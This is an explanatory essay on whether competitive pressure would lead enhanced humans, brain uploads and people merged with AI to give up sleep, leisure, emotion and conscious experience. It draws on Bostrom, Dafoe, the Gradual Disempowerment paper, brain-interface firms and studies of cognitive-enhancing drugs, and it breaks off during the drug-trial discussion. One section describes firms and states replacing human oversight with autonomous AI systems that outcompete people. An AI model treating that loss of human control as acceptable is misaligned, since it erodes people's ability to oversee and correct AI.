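# Would competition push enhanced, uploaded and AI-merged humans to give up sleep, leisure, emotion and experience?

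## What would it mean to enhance, upload or merge, and what is the worry?

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise healthy people's capacities above their usual level. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) traces the desire for it back to the Sumerian epic of Gilgamesh, a king who seeks a herb that will keep him from dying. The word "transhumanism" seems to come from the biologist Julian Huxley, who in 1957 hoped for "man remaining man, but transcending himself". More recently, progress in artificial intelligence has led some people to want to enhance their brains, move their minds into computers or join them to AI systems, because they expect machines to outdo anyone who stays as they are. But if people change in order to compete, competition may also shape what they become, since sleep, leisure, emotion and perhaps conscious experience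 take time or energy that a rival could spend on work.

Suppose a forty-year-old tax lawyer is competing with two colleagues for a partnership. The colleagues have started sleeping four hours a night, thanks to a treatment that does them no harm. They also hand about half of their thinking to an AI system, which reads the files, drafts the opinions and picks which clients to call first. They bill more hours than she does and make fewer mistakes. She likes sleeping, and she likes working problems through for herself, even though it's slow. Nobody has told her to change. If she copies them, all three will be sleeping four hours a night, and the partnership will probably go to whoever would have got it anyway.

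The treatment in this story is an enhancement, meaning a change to a healthy person's body or brain intended to raise a capacity above its usual level. The AI system probably isn't an enhancement. In *AI AS IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) classify a pocket calculator as a tool rather than an enhancement, because it multiplies correctly without making its owner any better at arithmetic. They use a broader term, "intellectual augmentation", for anything that improves a person's decisions or mental performance, whether or not it alters the person. Outsourcing means handing a mental function to an outside system. The distinction between enhancement and medicine is less clear. A paralysed person who moves a cursor by thought has regained an ordinary ability, but by a means that no healthy person has. Erler and Müller call such cases "therapeutic enhancements".

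An upload is a mind run as software from a detailed scan of a human brain. The economist Robin Hanson calls such a mind an "em", short for emulation. No uploads exist. They matter to the argument because their owners or operators could copy and edit them like other software. Removing a trait might then take an afternoon rather than the generations it would take biologically.

Merging means joining a human mind to AI so closely, by implant, interface or constant delegation, that the two act as one agent. A brain implant is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Someone who asks an assistant about everything and always does what it recommends may be nearer to merging than a patient whose implant moves a cursor. Erler and Müller discuss a man who relies on an assistant in roughly this way. According to the extended mind thesis, a controversial view in philosophy, his assistant would already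 be part of his mind.

Competition might remove unproductive traits, meaning those that reduce their bearer's output or growth in a given competition, whatever their value to the bearer. Grief for a dead friend may keep someone from working for weeks, but few people would want to lose the capacity for it. Conversely, a compulsion to check messages at midnight may win clients while being of no value to the person who has it. A trait can also be unproductive in one competition and productive in another. Erler and Müller note that mind-wandering, which an employer might want to eliminate, appears to help creative thinking. They also cite an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that the United States loses the equivalent of 1.23 million working days a year because workers sleep too little. Whether sleep, leisure, emotion and experience are unproductive at all is therefore a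 factual question, to be settled separately for each.

### Three sources of pressure

The lawyer can choose whether to keep up, but if she refuses, she falls behind. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, applies the same reasoning to the whole species. Erler and Müller report that he believes AI will make humans obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with it.

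Employers and states can also demand the change. A company called BrainCo designed a headband that reads the brain's electrical activity through the scalp and gives teachers figures on their pupils' attention. Some Chinese schools tried it, which caused considerable controversy. An employer could order staff to wear something similar. Erler and Müller find this less obviously wrong than ordering staff to have surgery, and compare it to compulsory training. They consider coercion a more serious worry in armed forces, where soldiers are expected to obey. Military analysts have already discussed brain interfaces that would interrupt pain and regulate fear in combat, and fear is a clear example of an emotion that an institution might prefer its members not to have.

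Selection is the process by which types that gain resources or copy themselves faster come to make up more of a population. It can happen without anyone choosing or ordering it. Suppose two halves of a population start with equal wealth. One half works through its evenings and its wealth grows by 10% a year, while the other takes the evenings off and its wealth grows by 5%. After fifty years the evening workers hold about 91% of the wealth, although nobody has changed their habits. The others are more than eleven times as rich as when they started, so selection alone has not impoverished them, but it has made them marginal. That may or may not be harmful, though it probably is if both groups bid for the same land or computer chips.

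A single case can involve all of these pressures, but they call for different remedies. A law against compulsory headbands would stop the firm from making the lawyer wear one. It would do little about her fear of losing the partnership, and nothing to stop firms of short sleepers from slowly taking business from other firms.

### Where the technologies stand in late 2026

Some drugs already enhance people modestly. Caffeine is the obvious example, and some healthy people take modafinil, a prescription medicine for narcolepsy, to stay alert. A drug that lets people sleep only four hours a night without harm is hypothetical. People can also use brain stimulation, such as transcranial direct current stimulation, in which a device passes a weak current through the scalp. The studies that Erler and Müller draw on suggest that this is fairly safe for healthy people, with some uncertainty about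 long-term use, but this safety evidence doesn't show how much the stimulation helps.

Some patients in trials already have implanted brain-computer interfaces. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, whom an accident had left paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive Neuralink's implant. Ashlee Vance writes in *The Merge* that a surgeon removed a disc of skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. More than thirty people have taken part in Neuralink's studies. In November 2026 the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let it begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. Hollie Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that people with ALS, a disease that progressively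 destroys the nerve cells behind voluntary movement, may be eligible. Neuralink did not say how large or long the trial would be, and the implant remains investigational.

A rival, Paradromics, implanted its first long-term device in June 2026, at the University of Michigan. The device records from individual neurons and turns intended speech into a synthetic voice or text. Paradromics reported that by September the recipient, a woman with motor neuron disease, was choosing her own words and had talked to her grandchildren by phone. In October the FDA allowed the company to recruit from across the United States for the trial, which is still an early feasibility study.

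These are large gains for the people concerned, but they are still some way from merging with AI. According to Silverman, the implant picks up the neural activity that goes with an intended movement, and software translates it into a computer command. The implant therefore stands in for a hand, although Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain". Nothing in the reports on either company suggests that recipients reason or remember better than before, and a healthy lawyer would gain little from a second way to move a cursor.

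She would also be taking a risk that nobody can yet quantify. In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Wen-Jun Tu (2026) reviewed the published evidence and found that patient groups were small and sometimes overlapped, and that long-term follow-up was incomplete. Tu warns against treating any of the designs as generally safe. One recorded harm is the loss of functions on which participants may have come to depend, which would be serious for someone who adopted an implant to keep a job.

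The companies intend to do more than restore lost function. Paradromics describes its purpose as moving from "restoring human function to advancing human possibility". Merge Labs is the most explicit about this aim. The research company, whose founders include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* sets out its reasoning. Electrodes work best right next to neurons, but they cover a small area, and pushing them deeper damages tissue and leaves scars that weaken the signal. Healthy people are unlikely to volunteer for such surgery in large numbers. Merge Labs therefore wants to read the brain with ultrasound, which reaches many centimetres into tissue, and to put proteins into neurons to make their activity easier to detect.

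Most of this does not exist in usable form. The proteins would presumably need a gene therapy to carry them, and no current one spreads widely enough through the brain. Making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Alex Blania, another of the founders, expects the work to take many years, and medical trials will come first. According to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), the interface would rely on AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. If the signal is poor, the software has to fill in some of what the person meant, and it could become hard to tell whether the person or the software made the decision.

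Other companies are also trying to avoid surgery. Headsets that record through the scalp are already on sale, but they measure brain activity only coarsely. In June 2026 the start-up Aleph published what it believes to be the most detailed image yet of the blood vessels in a living human brain, made with ultrasound through an intact skull. Because active neurons draw more blood, Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) presents the image as a step towards a wearable "mind interface". But the image shows only blood vessels, and reading thoughts would take several more steps. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *'The pieces are finally in place'*, reports that Bridge Neurotech, which raised $13.5 million in October, is also working on ultrasound. A third company, Subsense, is developing an interface made of nanoparticles that the user would inhale through the nose. Alexei Oreskovic (2026),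 in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that Kurzweil, long the best-known proponent of the idea that humans and machines will merge, has become an adviser there. An interface that lets a healthy person think together with an AI system is still conjecture.

Uploading is further off. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* defines whole brain emulation as a computational model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. To build one, researchers would have to record the brain's activity, map its structure, and run the model in a real or simulated body. No one has yet simultaneously recorded every spike from even 90% of any animal's neurons.

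Brain mapping has been most successful in the fruit fly. In September 2026, Google, the Janelia research campus and other partners announced a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented it to the public. According to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026), hobbyists soon used networks built from the map to play the video game Doom. The map contains about 166,700 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion, roughly half a million times as many.

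In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, showed a software replica of 139,255 fly neurons and about fifty million connections steering a virtual body, which walked, turned and groomed its antennae. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that the model has no rules by which its connections change with use, so it cannot form a memory. A human upload with the same defect would be useless to an employer and catastrophic for the person uploaded. Engineers have also run simulations approaching the human brain in scale, but these use much simplified neurons, and none could be a copy of anyone because nobody has mapped a whole human brain.

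Outsourcing to AI, by contrast, is already part of ordinary life. Erler and Müller's examples are voice assistants, software that helps doctors reach a diagnosis, and "robo-advisors" that manage savings, all fairly narrow. Vance, writing in 2026, can assume that people use AI through chat windows and through agents, which carry out whole tasks for them. This half of the lawyer's story could happen today and needs no surgery or scan. It is the only route to merging that large numbers of healthy people already take.

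### The two claims

The worry about competition, which Bostrom has put most starkly, is that over time, agents that keep experience and enjoyment for their own sake could lose out to agents that drop whatever doesn't help them compete. This would happen only if the traits people value don't help agents compete, can be removed without damaging something that does, and aren't protected by law or agreement. Each condition could hold for leisure but not for sleep, or for uploads but not for humans.

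The hope for merging is that people who join themselves to AI would keep both their place in the world and the things they care about. Blania told Core Memory that a brain interface matters as much as human-level AI itself, because it would make the technology meaningful to people and widen their experience. That is nearly the opposite of what Bostrom fears. But the usual reason for merging is to stay competitive, and a person who merges for that reason is still competing afterward. Whether their values would survive depends on which part of the merged agent makes the decisions, and on what happens to those who choose to keep something that slows them down.

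## How could competition remove traits that people value?

The history of life can look reassuring. Single cells evolved into animals with minds, some of those animals developed language and science, and in the past few centuries their descendants have become much richer and longer-lived. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes a "Panglossian view", which holds that this record gives good grounds to expect further progress, whether genes, ideas or technologies are evolving. The name comes from Dr Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, who teaches that all is for the best. Someone who held this view would worry little about the tax lawyer's predicament, reasoning that if her colleagues' way of life spreads, it does so because it works better, and that what works better has so far turned out well.

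Bostrom doubts that evolution's past success shows that success was likely. Suppose life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose. Every observer would live on one of the exceptions and look back on an unbroken run of success, so seeing such a run is poor evidence that it was likely. For most of his paper, though, he assumes that it was likely and considers whether the trend would continue. Minds and enjoyment may have given human ancestors a competitive advantage for reasons that will no longer apply. He also does not accept that whatever wins must deserve to win. If a plague wiped out every mammal, the outcome would be terrible even though the pathogens had proved fitter.

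### Tastes left over from another environment

A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that would have him. Almost nobody does this. Evolution left people with a desire for sex and an attachment to their children, which used to be enough to produce descendants, and contraception has since broken the connection. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that people's inherited dispositions no longer maximise their reproduction in the environment they live in. If technology and society stood still for long enough, he expects that people would come to want offspring for their own sake, or to recoil from birth control, though a culture of large families might spread faster than any gene. He cites a 1953 study of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth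 control, among whom the average woman had nine children. (The nine count only if they grow up to be Hutterites too.)

The disequilibrium helps people afford leisure and the other traits, because average income rises only when the economy grows faster than the population, as it has for about two centuries. The economist Thomas Malthus had argued that higher wages would let workers raise more children, until there were enough extra workers to push wages back down. On Bostrom's account this mechanism was real, but population growth has lagged behind the economy because people don't want as many children as they could have and a child takes around fifteen years to mature.

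A copied upload is an adult from its first moment, with every skill of the original, so Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double within days. Some uploads would surely want to copy themselves, and they would soon outnumber the ones who didn't. No economy could keep pace with unlimited copying, because the number of uploads would grow exponentially. Even settlers who spread out from Earth at the speed of light would gain resources only as a power of the time elapsed, which exponential growth eventually overtakes. A government that promised every upload a minimum income and let them all copy freely would soon be bankrupt. Unless somebody limited copying, the number of uploads would rise until a typical one earned barely enough to pay for its hardware.

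Suppose an upload's hardware costs $100 a day, and the upload earns exactly $100 by working without a break. An otherwise identical upload that spends 2% of its time listening to music earns $98, so it can't pay for the hardware it needs to survive. A well-paid human professional, by contrast, could spend 10% of her working time on music and still live comfortably.

### All work and no fun

Bostrom describes two ways such a population might evolve. In one, uploads hand over so many mental functions to specialised modules that eventually nobody conscious is left. In the other, which he calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun", everyone may stay conscious but lose most of what makes consciousness worth having. People enjoy humour, love, games, art, dancing and friendship for their own sake. Bostrom points out that these tastes exist because they were adaptive in the past, which is no reason to think they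 would be adaptive among uploads. The most competitive way of life might be "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

He uses "eudaemonic agent", from the Greek word for flourishing, to mean an agent that keeps conscious experience and activities enjoyed for their own sake. In the scenario, eudaemonic agents can lose out without anyone disliking them or setting out to destroy them. A client who looks for the cheapest good tax advice ends up paying for more copies of whichever adviser never stops working.

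Bostrom says he isn't predicting this. He sees no strong reason for or against assuming that future competition would favour such agents, and he recommends agnosticism. This makes the scenario hard to refute, but it provides little evidence on its own because its drudging uploads are imaginary.

### Two ways of being outcompeted

Bostrom distinguishes two senses of "outcompeted." Eudaemonic agents might gradually lose everything they own to their rivals and die out, as less efficient species usually do. Or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their shares of the population and of total wealth keep shrinking.

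A calculation shows how far apart these are. Suppose that people who have shed some trait hold 1% of all wealth, and people who keep it hold 99%. The shedders' wealth grows by 10% a year and the keepers' by 8%. Each year the ratio of the shedders' wealth to the keepers' rises by a factor of 1.10/1.08, or about 1.0185. The two groups draw level when that factor has compounded to 99, which takes

*t* = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.08) ≈ 250 years.

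The change seems small at first. The shedders' share grows from 1% to only 6% in the first century, and a keeper could reasonably dismiss them. But they hold half after 250 years, 94% after 400 years and 99% after 500 years.

Yet the keepers grow richer every year, and by the time the shedders catch up, the keepers are more than 200 million times as rich as when they started. Bostrom would still call the outcome a disaster, because the shedders are using space, matter and energy that eudaemonic agents could have used better. That judgement needs more support than he gives it. It assumes that the shedders' lives are worth much less than the keepers', which is plausible if the trait they gave up is consciousness but much less so if it is a taste for leisure. He also concedes later in the paper that non-eudaemonic agents could leave eudaemonic ones better off, if they increased total resources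 by enough to outweigh the eudaemonic agents' smaller share. His example is robots that own property but have no feelings.

But no economy can grow 200-million-fold on one planet. Once the total eventually stops rising, a group whose share is shrinking also has less in absolute terms. If growth stopped when the two groups had equal holdings, and the shedders kept the same relative advantage, the keepers' holdings would fall from half the total to 6% after 150 years and 1% after 250. So a group can go from harmless marginalisation to near-extinction even if its rivals' behaviour doesn't change.

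The time shedders need to catch up depends much more on how much the trait slows growth than on how many people have shed it. If the shedders started with a millionth of the wealth instead of a hundredth, they would need about 750 years instead of 250. If the keepers grew at 9% instead of 8%, the original 250 years would become 500. This explains why Bostrom expects fitness-maximising agents to prevail even if they start as a small minority. Persuading nearly everyone to keep a trait would only delay this, unless something else changed.

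If each year in the example were a day instead, the shedders would double about once a week and the keepers about every nine days, which is in the range that Bostrom suggests for uploads. The two groups would be equal in size after a little over eight months, and their starting shares would be reversed after about sixteen. Hardware would run out long before the population had multiplied 200-million-fold, so the uploads would almost immediately reach the stage where a falling share means falling numbers. If a law to protect the keepers took two years to pass, hardly any of them would be left by then.

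### Giving up before losing

The change may come even sooner than these timescales suggest, because people can foresee defeat. Bostrom makes this point about what he calls powers, such as states or blocs. A power might protect eudaemonic activities within its borders even though doing so lowers its output. Its rivals would then outgrow it, and the selection that had stopped among individuals would resume among powers. If its leaders foresaw this, they might cut back on those activities well before any rival overran them.

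Individuals can reason in the same way. In the growth example, the keepers still hold 94% of the wealth after a hundred years. But if they believe the forecast, many may give up the trait in the first year, and it could become rare within a decade, before selection has had much effect. This would happen even if the forecast were wrong. If the lawyer gives up sleep because she expects short sleepers to take over her profession, she loses the sleep whether or not they would have taken over.

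MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, separate these two processes when they discuss races to develop dangerous technologies. The most reckless companies or countries may grow faster than the rest, which is selection. More conscientious ones may also lower their standards to keep up. The difference matters in practice because reassurance might help an actor who changes out of fear, but it would not slow a rival who is already growing faster.

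### The same pressure on institutions

The uploads in Bostrom's paper are hypothetical, but firms and states already compete. In *AI Governance*, Allan Dafoe (2020) generalises from the worry that developers racing to build advanced AI will cut corners on safety. He argues that whenever keeping something of value reduces competitive performance, intense competition gives decision-makers a reason to sacrifice it. In the long run, the kinds of country, company or autonomous AI that spread may be ones that lock in bad values. Dafoe calls this value erosion, and cites Bostrom's 2004 paper as a discussion of it. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he says that once one group adopts an advantage, the others eventually come under pressure to adopt it too, and lose their resources to the fitter group if they don't.

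Dafoe's present-day examples include privacy and relative equality. The handbook chapter *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2022) adds Mark Zuckerberg's notes for an appearance before the US Congress. If anyone proposed breaking up Facebook, he planned to answer that this would strengthen Chinese companies. The notes are better evidence that executives find the argument convenient than that the competitive pressure is real, because a firm can always cite competition as a reason not to do something it never wanted to do.

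Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do because they have depended on human participation. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a harmful ideology needs living people to believe it. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, that dependence weakens. A firm that insists on close human oversight will decide more slowly than one that lets its AI systems act, and investors will notice. A state that keeps people in charge of its defence and economic planning may fall behind one that doesn't. This can happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asked.

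Kulveit and colleagues make an argument that closely resembles Bostrom's. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous while their share of economic influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure basic necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. They also describe an early surrender of the kind Bostrom feared, which they call "anticipatory disinvestment". If students expect software to take over translation, fewer will learn languages and fewer firms will train translators. The resulting shortage of translators then makes people more dependent on the software.

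But in their scenario, institutions stop using people, who needn't lose any traits themselves. The lawyer's firm may be comparing all its lawyers with software that doesn't sleep at all, though she has been thinking of her rivals as colleagues who sleep less. If so, by giving up sleep she would lose something she values without securing her position.

The trend that Kulveit and colleagues fear had not appeared in the broad figures they cite. Labour's share of US output had stayed near 60% for more than a century, and consumer spending was around 70% of output. Their best historical evidence concerns rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenues instead of taxing their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. This suggests that governments respond less to people they need less, but the comparison is limited because those governments still need people to staff their ministries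 and police forces. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet seen institutions that could do without people altogether.

### The historical record

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept much of the sceptic's objection that competition has gone on for centuries while life has improved. Competition between firms has made goods cheaper and more varied, and competition in science and culture tends to favour ideas that are true or useful. MacAskill and Moorhouse use "value erosion" for the possibility that competition starts making life worse once governments and economies no longer need human participation, and they cite both Dafoe and *Gradual Disempowerment* for the idea.

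Dafoe answers the sceptic by explaining why life improved. After the Industrial Revolution, human labour complemented machinery, so better machines made workers more valuable. States grew strong by having educated, free and cooperative citizens. For about two hundred years, what succeeded in competition also happened to be good for people. That may stop being true if AI mostly replaces labour. This account is plausible, but there are other possible explanations for the improvement, such as political movements that won rights for workers against their employers' wishes.

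Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the rise of farming to illustrate an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farmers could feed more people from a given area than hunter-gatherers, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they replaced. Assadi presents this account as a plausible reading of the archaeological and genetic evidence. If it is right, farming spread across most of the inhabited world because it supported more people, even though it made them worse off.

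Farming also shows how hard such changes are to judge, because the societies it made possible eventually produced medicine and written music. Assadi says that a future nobody chose needn't be a bad one. But the early farmers did not live to enjoy those benefits, and an upload that has lost its capacity for enjoyment would have no later benefit to look forward to.

### What the argument depends on

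The growth calculation is only arithmetic, so the dispute has to be about its premises. For competition to eliminate a valued trait, four things must be true:

1. Agents differ in whether they have the trait, and they pass the difference on.
2. The trait costs its bearers output or growth, even after allowing for everything it contributes.
3. The agents who keep it have no slack, meaning neither a surplus large enough to cover the cost nor a place where competitors can't reach them.
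4. Nobody can make and enforce an agreement to protect it.

If only the condition about slack fails, people who keep these traits can survive, but their share may still shrink. If any other condition fails, their share may not shrink.

Bostrom gives good reasons to expect variation. Uploads could check every copy against the original to prevent random mutations, but they would still learn, enhance themselves and combine in ways that nobody could fully predict. People also vary already, and some alive today would happily give up leisure and make thousands of copies of themselves. Inheritance is less certain. In the growth example, the shedders' advantage disappears if about 1.8% of them take the trait up again each year and no keeper drops it. Human children defy their parents at far higher rates than that, so a family of workaholics may not stay that way for long. An exact copy of a workaholic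 starts out as a workaholic, which is another reason the argument applies more strongly to uploads than to enhanced humans.

The traits differ most in how much they put a competitor at a disadvantage, and some, like mind-wandering, may help enough to make up for the time and energy they take. Bostrom's scenario assumes that the enjoyable activities don't. Applying it to sleep or emotion requires finding out what each does and what could do the same job with less time or energy.

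Societies can clearly keep some uncompetitive practices at present. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the policy probably makes them less competitive. He gives two reasons why such freedom might not last. First, if there is any limit to the wealth that people can extract from fixed resources, income per head must eventually stop growing, and population growth might then reduce it to subsistence. Second, technology has been changing so fast that no single set of practices has had time to displace the rest before conditions changed again. If progress slowed, selection could have time to remove the less competitive practices. Rapid progress in AI might therefore protect some uncompetitive habits for a while, though selection would need very little time in a population that doubled every week.

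Slack can also come from isolation. Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life for millennia because farmers had no ships that could reach them, and a few still live that way. People don't have that protection if clients can hire them from anywhere and they compete with software for the same work.

The remaining option is for competitors to agree on limits. If all the lawyers in the city could bind one another to sleep eight hours, none of them would lose a partnership by it, at least until a firm outside the agreement opened an office there. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could reliably stop outsiders from undercutting such agreements. Assadi allows for three possibilities: a world government, strong agreements among many powers, or technology that makes defence so much easier than attack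 that each group can ignore its rivals. He proposes multiplying the probabilities that each of these fails to appear, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each probability were one half, the chance of an evolutionary future would be at least one in eight, leaving aside the chance that humans die out or lose control to AI first.

The figure is a lower limit only if unrestrained competition always leads to an outcome nobody would have chosen. It also includes both good and bad outcomes. An estimate for All-Work-And-No-Fun would require multiplying the figure again by the probability that enjoyment hinders competitors more than it helps them, which neither Bostrom nor Assadi estimates.

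## Does competition already push people to alter themselves?

Suppose the tax lawyer has one rival, and they compete for fees worth 10. Enhancing costs either of them 2, including the treatment and its side effects. If both enhance or neither does, they split the fees equally. If only one does, she gets 8 and the other gets 2. The table shows what each has left after subtracting the cost of any enhancement, with the lawyer's figure first.

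| | Rival doesn't enhance | Rival enhances |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer doesn't enhance | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| Lawyer enhances | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |

If the rival doesn't enhance, the lawyer gets 6 by enhancing and 5 by refusing. If the rival does, the lawyer gets 3 by enhancing and 2 by refusing. She does better by enhancing whatever the rival does, and the rival can reason the same way. So both enhance and get 3, when each would have had 5 if both had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither lawyer has made a mistake, but she can't get back to 5 alone, because refusing while the other enhances would leave her with 2.

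Enhancing gives these two only a positional advantage, a benefit that comes from being ahead of others and vanishes when everyone has it. But enhancement could also be productive. Suppose that when both enhance, they do better work, clients bring them more of it, and the pool grows to 16. Each then takes 8, pays 2 and ends up with 6. A lawyer who refuses alone still ends up with 2, so the pressure to enhance remains, but both are now better off than before they enhanced.

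Enhancing leaves both of them better off only if the pool grows by more than 4, the total they spend on it. If the pool grew only to 12, each would end up with 4 instead of 5. The table also leaves out the effects on everyone else. If enhanced lawyers make fewer mistakes, their clients may gain even when the lawyers lose.

The race starts only if a lone enhancer takes more than 7, because otherwise the extra fees don't cover the cost. How hard competition pushes people therefore depends on how well an enhancement works, or at least how well they think it works. Most of the evidence comes from drugs, because healthy people already take them to work and study.

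### Who takes the drugs, and why

Most people who take something to perform better take caffeine. *Leistungssteigernde Mittel im Alltag und im Arbeitsleben* (Milin, Ebel and Schäfer, 2026) reviews surveys of such use, most of them German. In the largest German survey, of 22,101 adults, 62.4% had used caffeinated drinks for this purpose in the past year, and 3.7% had taken prescription drugs without a medical reason. In a survey of 11,197 German employees, the figure for prescription drugs was 2.6%. Rates were higher among students at the University of Mainz, at 10.4% in 2019, 11.3% in 2020 and 8.0% in 2021, but these figures include cannabis and illegal stimulants.

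If a race were well under way, drug use should be rising, but it isn't clear whether it is. The Mainz figures show no steady rise. Jones and Newton (2024), in *Prevalence of the use of prescription stimulants as "study drugs"*, found low use among British students and inconclusive evidence of an increase. But Kappes, Cohn and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond attention*, cite a global survey in which 14% of respondents had taken such drugs in the past year, up from 5% in 2015. They also cite American estimates ranging from 2.1% to 58.7%, depending on the sample. Because estimates vary so much between samples, a change in who answers the survey could easily look like a trend.

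Doctors in training are a better test, because they work long hours and compete for posts. Etheridge, Kennedy and colleagues surveyed all 638 residents at the University of Utah for *Cognitive enhancing supplements and medications in United States Resident Physicians* (2022) and got 296 replies. They estimated that 19.2% had used amphetamines, 11.1% modafinil and 6.3% methylphenidate, the stimulant sold as Ritalin. Only 7.1% reported attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the usual reason for prescribing amphetamines or methylphenidate. These figures come from one institution. More than 80% of the residents also skipped the question about how often they took the drugs, so some may have tried them once as students.

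Most of the residents feared being left behind professionally. Yet most denied feeling pressure to take the drugs because colleagues did, and most thought they could meet expectations without them. Those who did feel such pressure were only slightly more likely to take medication (an odds ratio of 1.05). People may underestimate how much their colleagues influence them. Or the residents may be competing against a standard, such as an exam or a senior doctor's expectations, rather than watching one another closely.

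Occupational physicians surveyed for *The relevance of pharmacological neuroenhancement for stress and resilience* estimated that 10.9% of the employees in their care regularly took prescription drugs to enhance themselves, and they suspected performance pressure was a main reason. Their estimate is about four times the share of German employees who admit to doing so even once in a year. Employees have reason to hide it, but the physicians were partly guessing, since four in five said that employees rarely or never asked them about such drugs.

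Much of this use seems to be an attempt to keep going, not to get ahead. Milin and colleagues describe people who take something because they are tired, anxious or in pain and have to work anyway. The researchers include prescribed painkillers, which 41.6% of manual workers in a Spanish study had taken within a year, because some people may take them mainly to avoid sick leave. Sport has bans, tests and penalties for performance-enhancing drugs, but ordinary workplaces have nothing comparable. *Effort–Reward Imbalance at Work and Prescription Drug Misuse* estimates that about 1.8 million Germans a year misuse prescription drugs to improve their thinking, some 400,000 of them relatively often. It links this misuse to excessive commitment to work, and warns that colleagues who find out may feel they have to do the same to keep up.

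Interviews give that warning some support. In *Towards a Moral Ecology of Pharmacological Cognitive Enhancement in British Universities*, one student said he would feel more inclined to start taking the drugs if he had five friends and was the only one not taking them. But friends who didn't take them discouraged others, so peer influence can also keep drug use low in a group.

Vignette experiments test this more directly. Researchers vary the details of an imaginary situation at random and ask people how they would judge it or what they would do. Sattler, Forlini and colleagues (2013) gave such vignettes to students at four German universities in *Impact of Contextual Factors and Substance Characteristics on Perspectives toward Cognitive Enhancement*. Overall, the students had little willingness to take any substance for enhancement, and most thought doing so was morally unacceptable. Walter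 Veit, a philosopher, summarises an experiment by Dinh and colleagues in which people found enhancement more acceptable if more of the user's peers did it, and if authority figures encouraged it.

Dinh's respondents also found enhancement *less* acceptable in more competitive settings. This is weaker evidence against a race than it seems, because people may be willing to use an enhancement they find unacceptable. *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) found that people's moral view of an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it. Someone can regard a drug as cheating and still take it when a rival does, as we would expect in a prisoner's dilemma, where both players would prefer that nobody enhanced.

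### What the drugs do for healthy people

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies of people who were not short of sleep. Modafinil improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations, while d-amphetamine had no detectable effect. Methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Its effects were larger on recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42).

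On these figures, if two people picked at random took the same test and only one had taken methylphenidate, that person would score higher about 56% of the time. If fees in the lawyers' game went to the higher scorer, a lone enhancer would take about 5.6 out of 10, which is well short of 7 and too little to justify the cost of 2. Even if only recall mattered, she would take about 6.2. The drug would help more between closely matched rivals, because a small improvement would decide more of their contests, and the cost might be below 2 for an inexpensive drug with mild side effects. Still, on this evidence the drugs are too weak to force many people into a race.

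Trials of more realistic tasks are no more encouraging. In *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025), 75 healthy students studied four short texts and sat an exam on them a day later. Some took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying, some took it before the exam, and the rest took only placebos. Their average grades were 6.6, 7.0 and 6.4 out of 10, differences small enough to be due to chance. However, with about 25 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a large benefit, of around 0.8 standard deviations, and may have missed a modest one like that found by Roberts and colleagues.

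*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a harder kind of problem. Players were given items with different weights and values, and had to find the most valuable set that a knapsack with a weight limit could hold. Choosing the items with the most value per unit of weight often gives a good answer but not the best one, and as items are added there are soon too many combinations to check. Forty people attempted these problems four times, once each after taking methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo.

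On the drugs, participants tried harder but did slightly worse. They found the best answer about as often as on the placebo, roughly half the time, but the average value of their knapsacks fell a little. With methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as on the hardest ones without it. They also moved more items in and out, and each move gained them less. Bowman and colleagues traced this to the participants' first full knapsack, which was more random on the drugs and so left them more to correct.

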